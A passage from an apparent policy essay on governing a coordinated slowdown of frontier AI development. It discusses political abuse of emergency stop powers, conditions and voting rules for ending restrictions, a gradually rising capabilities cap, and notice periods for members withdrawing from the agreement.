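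A regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous run could also stop a company for political reasons. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the SAFE AI Act would give emergency powers to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. Secret criteria would make abuse harder to prove. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Published criteria, written reasons, fast court review and emergency orders that expire would make political abuse harder. Companies could also use these safeguards to delay a justified order, so the stop should remain in force while a court reviews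 it.

### Resuming development

The agreement also has to settle how the slowdown ends. A fixed date is simple, but companies can prepare a burst of training for when it arrives. A condition ties the end to the reason for slowing down, though someone has to judge whether the developers have met it. OpenAI's proposed milestones, such as better ways of monitoring a model's reasoning, would be fairly specific. MIRI would wait until developers can build superintelligence safely, which it says could take decades. A public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in 2025 sets an even broader test, requiring "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

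The voting rule may matter as much as the condition. A single member can prolong the restrictions indefinitely if lifting them requires unanimous agreement, or end them if renewing them does. On a council of two, either country would have this power. A fixed minimum period followed by regular renewals would at least prevent a sudden exit in the first months.

Lifting the limits gradually would reduce the burst of progress from ideas that accumulated during the slowdown. A capabilities cap that rose from 15 to 65 per cent in steps of five points a quarter would take two and a half years, and regulators could hold it at any step if the latest models looked dangerous. Inspections would have to continue while the cap rose.

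Members also need a rule for leaving early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. If inspectors left on the day a country gave notice, a cluster of 290,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in those three months, nearly enough for a complete training run at the loosest proposed limit. A departing member should therefore remain subject to inspections and limits until the notice period ends, and that period should be long enough for the other members to restart their own programmes.
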